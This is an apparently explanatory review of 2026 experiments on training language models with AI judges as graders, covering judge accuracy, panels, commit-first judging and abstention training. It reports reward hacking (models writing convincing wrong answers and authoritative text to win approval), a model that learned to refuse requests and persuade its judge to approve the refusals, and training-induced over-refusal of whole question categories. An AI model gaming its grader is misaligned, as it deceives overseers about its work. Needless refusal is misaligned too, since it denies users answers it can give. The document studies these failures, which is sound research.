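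This test measures only how models answer questions. A model that declines to state a fact may still grade someone else's version of it, as Davidson and colleagues saw with the smallest version of GPT-5.4. Many grading prompts also allow only "correct" or "incorrect". The low rates for the Gemini models show that a model can learn to hold back when answering, but the same model may not do so as a judge.

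A developer also cannot detect ignorance by asking for the verdict again, because a judge that always associates Hue with the word "capital" will give the same verdict each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time, yet its scores had almost no correlation with human ratings in mathematics (0.03) or reasoning (0.08).

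### How much of the dependence remains

Partial correlations as small as those on MMLU-Pro, 0.13 to 0.29, can occur even when the reward is much better on questions the judge can answer. Suppose that a judge can answer half of a test's questions, and that half of the answers it grades in each group are right. It grades 85% of answers correctly on the questions it can answer and 65% on the others, with its errors spread evenly over right and wrong answers. The correlation between answering and judging is then 0.23. But the judge's discrimination is 0.70 on the questions it can answer and 0.30 on the others, so the training signal is less than half as strong when it does not know the answer.

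There is good evidence that a judge's grades get much worse on questions it cannot answer. But a discrimination of 0.30 is still well above zero, so it is wrong to say, as a general rule, that a judge cannot grade what it cannot answer.

The judges did worse on these questions mostly because they lacked the right answer. In *No Free Labels*, giving judges a correct reference answer restored most or all of the lost agreement on the same questions. Holding the correctness of the graded answer fixed does not rule out other causes, such as long or confusing answers, but a reference would have helped much less if the answers had simply been hard to follow.

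A judge that cannot answer the question itself probably loses less accuracy in mathematics, where it can find a mistake by following the working, than on facts and local customs, where the text may contain no sign of the error.

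## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an uninformed judge

Training can teach a model to give the wrong answers that its judge accepts most often, such as the authoritative-sounding answers described earlier. Several experiments from 2026 measured the size of this effect by training models on a judge's verdicts and comparing their answers with an answer key not used in training.

### A model that graded its own answers

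In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B grade its own answers to GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without a reference answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate problems against the answer key.

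Qwen3-4B can solve most of these problems if it reasons first. Zhou switched its reasoning off and had it reply in a short fixed format, which lowered its accuracy to about 21% and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject. The judge accepted 72% of answers at the start of the two rounds and 94% at the end, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed at about 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

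The share of all answers that a judge accepts is its pass rate. With rewards of 1 and 0, it equals the average reward, so the earlier formula applies:

pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Before training, the TPR was 0.96 and the FPR was 0.65, which gives 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.72. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between the judge's report and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

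The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. Both rates are then 1, and the gap equals 1 − accuracy. This model is right 20% of the time, so its gap can be at most 80 points, and training brought it to 74.

The ceiling that Zhou calls falsifiable must hold as long as accuracy doesn't fall, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. An experiment can still show how close training comes to it.

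| Model and test | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap, in points | Gap after training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, a variant of GSM8K, reasoning on | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89% | 11 | −4 |

A large gap requires both low accuracy and a lenient judge. When Llama 3.1 8B was both the model being trained and the judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the gap grew less than it did with Qwen.

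Training made Qwen3-4B's wrong answers more convincing. Because the model was its own judge, training could also have made it more lenient. To control for this, Zhou had an untrained copy grade wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 problems. The copy accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The accepted errors were mostly tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter than before.

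In a control run, Zhou kept the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed. With the judge's rewards, the pass rate rose by 14 points but accuracy did not rise, so the inflation came from the judge's rewards, not the training method. Using the judge may have reduced learning only slightly, though, since the model learned so little even from correct rewards in such a short run.

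Inflation does not always happen. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B in both roles. The pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

A second judge could correct the first if the two made different mistakes. Zhou had other models grade the same wrong answers from Qwen3-4B, without any further training. The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

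| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% |

Neither Llama nor Gemma was used in the training, but both accepted more wrong answers after it. The panel's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.09. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. The average across all three was worse, and the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers.

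The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. That is only 8 points below the panel's actual rate, so the panel failed mostly because training had made every judge accept more wrong answers.

Suppose each of three judges accepts 80% of the wrong answers that look plausible and 20% of those that do not, and half of the wrong answers look plausible. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%, of wrong answers. But because plausibility influences all three judges, they all accept 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, they all accept 0.8³, or 51%.

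Zhou proves that changing the voting rule can't fix this. As errors become more plausible, each judge accepts more of them, so the panel accepts at least as many as before, whether it requires a majority, a unanimous vote or a weighted score. The proof assumes that all the verdicts depend on the same sense of plausibility. A judge that worked out the answer separately, or ran a check, would break that assumption.

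Training with the panel's grades as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers after this training, up from 56%.

Shared errors also limit panels that take no part in training. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

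effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / [1 + 8 × 0.39]). Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1 / 0.39).

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the same nine judges reached about 94%. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of this gap, even when the weights were based on the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included statements on which people disagreed.

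Better judges may make even more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic grader and found that both tended to make mistakes on the same items.

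Choosing a judge from another model family still helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and judges on nine sets of tasks. The gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a judge accepted was largest when the judge came from a different family than the solver and smallest when a model judged itself. Strong solvers were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

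Lu and colleagues graded ordinary answers, whereas Zhou's answers came from a model that had learned to satisfy a judge. When Zhou trained a Qwen model with Llama as the judge, the final gap was 40 points, compared with about 61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself. Using a judge from another model family therefore seems to reduce the damage but not prevent it.

### Making the judge answer first

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to solve the problem itself before grading, and to reject the answer if it is unsure. Zhou tried this on the errors that training had produced, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of them. The judge could already see the proposed answer and apparently followed it instead of working independently.

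Commit-first judging prevents this by requiring the judge to write "My answer:" and a result before it makes any comparison. The judge accepts the proposed answer only if the two match. The proposed answer can stay in the prompt throughout. The same judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers under this method. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had finished its own answer gave the same low rate, and the judge accepted 97% of the right answers, a discrimination of 0.96.

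The judge now behaves as Chen and colleagues assumed in their model, accepting a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the problems when it can reason, so its false positive rate should be at most 0.07. Under the simpler instruction the rate was 0.719, about ten times higher, which is good evidence that the judge was deferring to the answer it saw. Part of the improvement from solving the problem first may come from longer reasoning, though. In the experiments with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048.

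Zhou also tested the method as a reward, repeating the training of Qwen3-4B with verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the pass rate did not inflate. The trained model's accuracy stayed about the same, so the better reward prevented damage but did not improve the model's mathematics.

All of this worked because the judge could solve the problems when allowed to. The trained model was inaccurate only because Zhou had turned its reasoning off. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a judge does not use an ability it has, which is a different problem from lacking that ability.

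Suppose instead that a judge solves only 30% of the questions. Its own answer is wrong on the other 70%, so it rejects about 70% of right answers. Its false positive rate (FPR) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.70, depending on how often it makes the same mistake as the trained model.

| When the judge and the trained model are both wrong, their answers match | TPR | FPR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
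| never | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| half the time | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| always | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

(The table assumes that the judge does equally well on the questions that the trained model gets right and on those it gets wrong.)

Commit-first judging cures deference to the shown answer, not ignorance. A judge that believes the capital was Hue will still reward "Hue".

Zhou saw the method fail in this way on programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge selected one. Zhou then measured the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

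*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from the judge. Each new batch started from the two best programs in the previous one. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

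| Task | Highly rated but wrong, ordinary judge (two runs) | Highly rated but wrong, commit-first judge (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping ranges of numbers | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge noticed the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The commit-first judge compared each program with its own correct solution and stopped rewarding the fault. On the second task, the commit-first judge's solution was wrong because it accepted badly written durations it should have rejected. In one run, the surviving programs scored exactly the same on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

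The pairing of judge and task mattered more than the judge's general strength. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, solved the range task in all three separate attempts, and as an ordinary judge on this task it gave high marks to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. Opus solved the task in only one of three separate attempts, so it was somewhat lucky to commit to a correct solution.

Gozel suggests having a judge solve the tasks before trusting it to grade them. This check cost a few pence per judge in the study, but someone must still know the right answers or have tests for them. The experiment was small, with four tasks, only two of which left room for such errors, and it involved selecting programs rather than training a model.

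Developers seem to rarely use commit-first judging. Gozel examined 24 standard grading prompts from eight popular software packages, and none required it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the proposed answer already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of errors when it worked this way.

### Training against better and worse judges

If a judge's errors set the limit, a better judge should do less harm. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* with 12 pairings of a trained model and a judge. The trained models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges, which stayed fixed during training, had between 0.6 and 8 billion. The judges saw a GSM8K problem and a solution, and answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first or seeing a reference answer.

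Each run used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. For six of the pairings, the table shows the share of answers to 200 separate problems that were correct and the share that the judge accepted.

| Trained model | Judge | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
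| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

No pairing showed a detectable gain in accuracy. The largest average gain at any time was just under 4 points, about what chance could produce with 200 problems.

To test whether the judges had prevented improvement, Wang repeated the training with correct rewards and tested the models on 500 problems. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, so a short run could improve it when the rewards were correct. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. The judge therefore may not have kept the 0.5B model from improving, although the weaker judges clearly made that model worse.

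A developer watching the training could easily have missed the problem. When the 1.5B model trained with the 3B judge, the accuracy of its randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most likely answer changed by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently. The same happened early in training with correct rewards, so a developer could not have used the rise to detect bad grading.

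Wang measured how deeply each model exploited its judge by asking how much of the judge's initial resistance to wrong answers had disappeared:

depth = (FPR late in training − FPR at the start) / (1 − FPR at the start)

When the 0.5B model was trained against the 7B Qwen judge, the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.16 to 0.47. That is 0.31 out of a possible rise of 0.84, a depth of about 0.37. The 1.5B judge's FPR rose from 0.45 to 0.99, a depth of 0.98. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training tended to be exploited less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). Size alone was a poor predictor of depth. With the same 0.5B model, the depth was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge.

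Even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers by the end of training. In one wrong answer, the 1.5B model set up the problem correctly but gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. A language model sorted 220 of the accepted wrong answers by the first mistake in each. The most common was a wrong plan for solving the problem, and the second most common was an arithmetic error. The mistakes were all visible in the text, so a judge with time to reason might have caught many of them.

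The errors also carried over to other judges less than those in Zhou's study did. Wrong answers that satisfied the 1.5B Qwen judge were hardly more likely than before to satisfy a 3B Llama model, while those that satisfied the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly carried over. Some of a weak judge's errors may therefore be specific to that judge, and another judge could catch them.

### Whether skill or a lead over the trained model matters

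Researchers disagree about whether a judge only needs to be skilled enough itself or must be more skilled than the model being trained. In the first case, a judge that resists exploitation by today's model should also resist a more capable one. In the second, the judge would become less reliable as the model improved, and developers would have to keep replacing it.

Wang defined the lead using the judge's ranking score s, the chance that it rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, and the trained model's starting accuracy a:

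lead = ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(a / (1 − a))

The 3B Qwen judge had a ranking score of 0.844 on the 0.5B model's answers, 33% of which were right, so its lead was 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. Wang planned two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead had less skill. The last column gives the number of steps before the depth of exploitation reached one half.

| Comparison | Trained model and judge | Lead | Ranking score | Steps |
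|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B with Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 |
| First | 1.5B with Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 |
| Second | 0.5B with Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 |
| Second | 1.5B with Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 |

In both comparisons, the model exploited the judge with the larger lead sooner. This favors the skill account, but two comparisons are too few to establish it.

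The full set of 12 pairings cannot settle the matter either. For any one trained model, the lead is the judge's skill minus a fixed number, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Distinguishing the two measures requires comparing different trained models, and Wang had only two. The time before exploitation correlated at 0.51 with skill and 0.15 with the lead, but the uncertainty range for each included zero. Several pairings also shared a judge, so they are less informative than 12 separate experiments.

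Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against the model's 61%). The study therefore hardly tested clearly weaker judges, the case that matters most for the lead account.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same scoring model, and the larger one did not exploit it more. This result favors skill, but it contradicted some of the researchers' unpublished findings.

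Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found some support for the lead account in creative writing. They used a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing to grade models of different sizes. The 8B model's writing peaked after about 130 steps and then got worse. The 4B model's peaked at about 320, and the smaller models kept improving until nearly the end. With judges that answered directly, however, larger models reached higher quality.

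### Larger models and longer runs

Zhou and Wang both relied mainly on school mathematics, small models and short training runs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition-style problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge had no answer key and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model's reward was the average of eight of the judge's separate verdicts.

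The trained model started slightly below the judge's accuracy and rose to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% under correct rewards. This improvement is evidence against the strict version of the examiner argument, because the model learned to solve more problems than its judge could. But its accuracy then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

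By the end of training, the model had learned to write for the judge, using an authoritative tone and commenting on its own work. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to a few words, the model exploited the judge faster. This does not settle the dispute over the judge's skill and its lead over the model, since weakening the judge reduces both.

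The researchers had more success when they added a critic. A second copy of the trained model argued that each answer was wrong, and the judge read both sides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between training with the ordinary judge and training with correct rewards, and then held up much longer. The critic can contribute ability that the judge lacks because it is a copy of the stronger model. But it also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every case by writing at length when it had no word limit. The test covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a faulty step. When a fact is disputed, the judge may have no way to tell which side is right.

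Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models for up to 1,200 steps on general requests such as writing tasks. They first taught small judges to imitate the scores of a much stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges' scores as the reward. Among judges that did not reason, models took longer to exploit the larger ones and reached higher peak performance with them, but every trained model eventually exploited its judge.

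Liu and colleagues found that one model trained with a judge that reasoned had learned to refuse requests and add text that persuaded the judge to approve the refusal. Until the researchers read the answers, judges that reasoned had seemed to work much better, because gpt-oss-120b also gave the trained models high scores. This tactic also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public test of creative writing, where the 8-billion-parameter model beat the standard comparison model about 90% of the time. A stronger judge can therefore share a weakness that a model found while training against a smaller one.

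The high scores mostly appeared after 700 to 1,000 steps. Wang's longest runs lasted 250 steps, so they could not have shown a strategy that takes this long to develop.

A judge's accuracy before training also doesn't reliably predict how well it works as a reward. In the creative writing study, judges that reasoned agreed more often with the reference judge on a fixed test, but judges that answered directly produced better-rated writing in seven of eight comparisons. The larger direct judges did help, even when they were bigger than the trained model. These ratings came from another language model, and when Raychev and colleagues used a different one, it preferred the direct judges' results in only 42 of 80 cases.

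*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that accuracy did not protect a judge from being exploited either. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one, although both judges had reference answers.

Better judges usually delayed or limited exploitation in these experiments, but no study found a skill level at which it reliably stopped. The experiments also provide little evidence about judges that lack relevant facts. The judges in the mathematics experiments could often have found the errors by working through the problem, and the writing tasks had no single right answer. None of the training runs used facts that the researchers had confirmed the judge did not know.

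## What a trained model takes over from its grader

A judge grades only the model's answers to the training questions, and the trained model then answers new questions without it. In 814 training runs on factual questions, Yue and Vance tested how much of the judge's knowledge, and how many of its mistakes, carry over to new questions.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give a short answer or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions from one of three collections (TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-open) and tested the model on about 750 others. The graders were:

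- an answer key
- five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, without reference answers
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without reference answers
- one of the five smaller judges, Qwen3.5-9B, with the reference answer in its prompt
- the trained model's own majority vote, taken before training

### Why answering pays only above even odds

With rewards of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", answering pays only when the model is right more than half the time. Suppose the model responds to a question eight times and says "I don't know" twice. GRPO then produces these advantages:

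| The other six answers | Group mean | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 1 wrong | 0.75 | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong | 0.25 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |

Training makes "I don't know" less likely when most answers are right and more likely when most are wrong. But if the judge mistakenly rejects all five right answers in the top row, "I don't know" gets +1.73 and each right answer gets −0.58, so the model learns to say "I don't know" to a question it can answer correctly.

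To score the trained models on new questions, Yue and Vance recalculated the reward using the true answers and multiplied it by 100. A model that always says "I don't know" scores 50. An answer counted as right if it matched the answer key or if Sonnet judged it correct in a separate check. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's check on 93% of the items on which they reached a verdict.

### Single answers hardly carry over

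When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model mostly learned that answer for that one question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points more often on new questions.

A grader with meaningless errors showed the same thing. It accepted a fixed 35% of all pairs of a question and a wrong answer, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a model could learn. After the model was trained, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of its wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would produce.

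A lenient judge still does harm, because the model trained on its grades never learns to abstain. On PopQA, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the Qwen3.5 judge at its default threshold, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

The trained models took over just as little from correct verdicts. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a rule that needs no training. The rule samples 32 answers to each question from the original model and abstains on the questions where the fewest agree. It was set to abstain as often as the trained model did. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained with the reference-based judge scored 1.0 above it, both within the margin of error.

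Per 100 new questions, models trained with these three well-informed graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers and changed 1.1 to 1.5 right answers to wrong ones. Training on the model's own vote, which supplies no outside knowledge, also corrected some answers and made others wrong. Compared with that training, the answer key added a net 0.4 right answers per 100 questions, Sonnet 0.8 and the reference-based judge 1.2. Such small gains are not surprising, since learning that Saigon was the capital of South Vietnam does not help a model name the capital of the Ottoman Empire.

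The form of an answer carried over, because a model can use the same form for any question. In all eight runs, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions. After training with a judge based on OLMo 2, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences. Of the questions it answered but had previously got wrong, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. The judge had not taught it those facts, and Sonnet may have marked a few of the new answers correct only because it was lenient.

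### Doubts about a category do carry over

Before training, Llama named Saigon as the capital of South Vietnam in all 32 samples. After training with a strict version of the Qwen3.5 judge, it said "I don't know" in all six runs. It did the same for Yugoslavia, Austria-Hungary and the Roman Empire. It had known 187 capitals of former states, none of them in the training set, and now refused to name 98% of them. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

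The training set contained 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers because it required a probability above 0.98. Yue and Vance had raised the threshold that high so that the judge would accept only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. For example, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

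Any grader this strict has to reject many right answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share A of all answers, then

share of right answers rejected ≥ 1 − A / ρ

About 83% of Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions were right, and the judge accepted only 37% of all answers, so it must have rejected at least 55% of the right ones. Which right answers a judge rejects depends on where it is uncertain. When the researchers instead rejected right answers at random, enough to make the trained model abstain as often as it did with a judge, Llama refused about half of the questions about capitals of former states and Qwen2.5 about a fifth. With the four judges in this comparison, Llama refused 89 to 98% of these questions and Qwen2.5 53 to 82%.

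To test whether the 12 training answers caused the loss, the researchers copied the Qwen3.5 judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Averaged over three runs each, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The results of the two sets of runs did not overlap.

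A similar experiment at the strict threshold used a copy of another judge's rejections:

| Of the 12 training answers, rejected | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Just four rejected answers among 750 training questions were enough for Llama to give up most of the category.

At the strict threshold, Llama also refused to give 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The judges were only less confident about former states, but the model learned something close to a rule against answering questions about them.

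After training with the Qwen3.5 judge, Llama could still answer most of the questions it refused. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those questions.

A wrongful rejection does less damage when the model can avoid it and still be right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made an arithmetic checker reject right answers that used a particular format. This only delayed training, because the model dropped the format and kept solving the problems. But if a grader rejects the right answer to a question about the capital of South Vietnam, the model has no other right answer to switch to, and "I don't know" earns half a point.

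Most of the wrong rejections were probably due to the judge's strictness rather than missing knowledge. On TriviaQA, the Qwen3.5 judge could itself answer 81% of the questions on which it rejected Qwen2.5's correct answers, and 67% of those on which it rejected Llama's. Missing knowledge also contributed, since the judge could answer well over 90% of the questions on which it accepted correct answers.

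Replacing the judge with a vote of five judges did not help. As in the experiments on shared errors, the judges tended to make the same mistakes. At the strict setting, their majority vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the trained models refused to answer 85% (Qwen2.5) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states. The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a looser version would have rejected only two to four of the 12. The researchers did not train with that version, so it might help.

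Keeping the judge lenient and giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.85 did not help either. This protected the former-state capitals, but Qwen2.5 abstained half as often as it did with the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

### Finding a lost category

A developer could easily miss such a loss, because the judges changed which questions the models refused but had little effect on how many. Across all new questions, models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100, and models trained with equally strict random rejections withheld 26.6.

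Yue and Vance recommend a check before training. The developer has the judge grade the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counts the rejections for each kind of question. This needs no labels, because most answers that a model repeats in at least 31 of 32 samples are right. After training, the developer should also count refusals for each kind of question.

By counting rejections, the researchers identified a second lost category, questions asking which country a place is in. On 2,569 new PopQA questions, models trained with the strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had reliably answered correctly. Models trained with random rejections refused 42%, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

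The check before training is less reliable than this success suggests. For Llama, it ranked ten kinds of question in roughly the right order at the strict threshold (a rank correlation of 0.65). At the more lenient threshold, which a developer would be more likely to choose, its ranking had little relation to the right order (0.14). Capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten, 18%, because most of the training questions were about familiar countries. A developer who had not thought to check former states separately would have considered capitals safe.

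The size of the loss is also uncertain at lenient thresholds. At thresholds where the Qwen3.5 and Mistral judges accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused an average of 42% and 38% of former-state capitals, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%. With two other judges, it lost only 3% and 7%.

### Training on the model's own vote

If a trained model picks up its grader's doubts but little of its knowledge, a grader without opinions might be better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". The labels stayed fixed throughout training, unlike those in the earlier majority-vote experiments that collapsed.

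The table compares the scores on new questions. The last column shows how many of the 32 samples had to agree before the model's most common answer was right at least half the time.

| Trained model and questions | Own vote | Answer key | Agreement needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 |
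| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 |

On average, models trained on their own vote scored 0.2 points lower than models trained on the answer key, with a margin of error of about one point. They also kept answering most questions about the capitals of former states. Qwen2.5 refused 9% of these questions and Llama refused 11%.

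The average somewhat overstates how well the own vote did, because the NQ-open answer key compared strings and rejected 37 to 39% of the right answers. Without NQ-open, the own vote scored about 1.2 points below the key. However, the table leaves out four of the six Qwen2.5 runs with the NQ-open key, in which the model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. None of the 18 own-vote runs failed in this way.

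Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA was the exception because the model was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time but was still rewarded as correct. Trained on this reward, the model abstained on only 12% of new questions. Raising the requirement to 27 matching samples brought its score back to the level reached with the answer key.

A developer needs labelled questions to discover this problem. The Qwen3.5 judge could not replace them. In the overconfident case, it accepted 77% of the answers just above the cutoff, although fewer than half were right. A hundred labels gave only a rough estimate of the number of matching samples at which an answer is as likely to be right as wrong. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the estimate was typically 25 instead of 29, and it ranged from 15 to 31 depending on which questions the researchers drew.

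Some error in the cutoff is tolerable. In the runs tested, the model's own vote stayed within a point of the answer key when the cutoff was anywhere from two samples below the even-odds point to twelve above it. It therefore seems safer to set the cutoff a few samples above the estimated even-odds point than exactly at it, though the researchers derived this range from these same runs.

### Whether the grader can do without knowledge

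Yue and Vance conclude that the grader needs no knowledge of its own, but their results qualify this. Training with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than training with the model's own vote, and training with the reference-based judge scored 3.1 points higher. Both preserved the former-state capitals. About 0.8 points of Sonnet's advantage came from changed answers and 0.9 from better choices about which answers to withhold. The estimate of one corrected answer per hundred questions therefore leaves out part of what a knowledgeable grader adds.

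The task also suits the model's own vote, because the model mainly has to learn when to answer, and agreement among its samples is already a fairly good guide to that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, studied a training method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the same incentive on a different scale. They compared it with withholding the untrained model's answers when its samples disagreed in meaning. When the two methods answered equally often, 84 to 85% of the answers each withheld would have been wrong. Training therefore barely improved the choice of which answers to withhold, as Yue and Vance also found.

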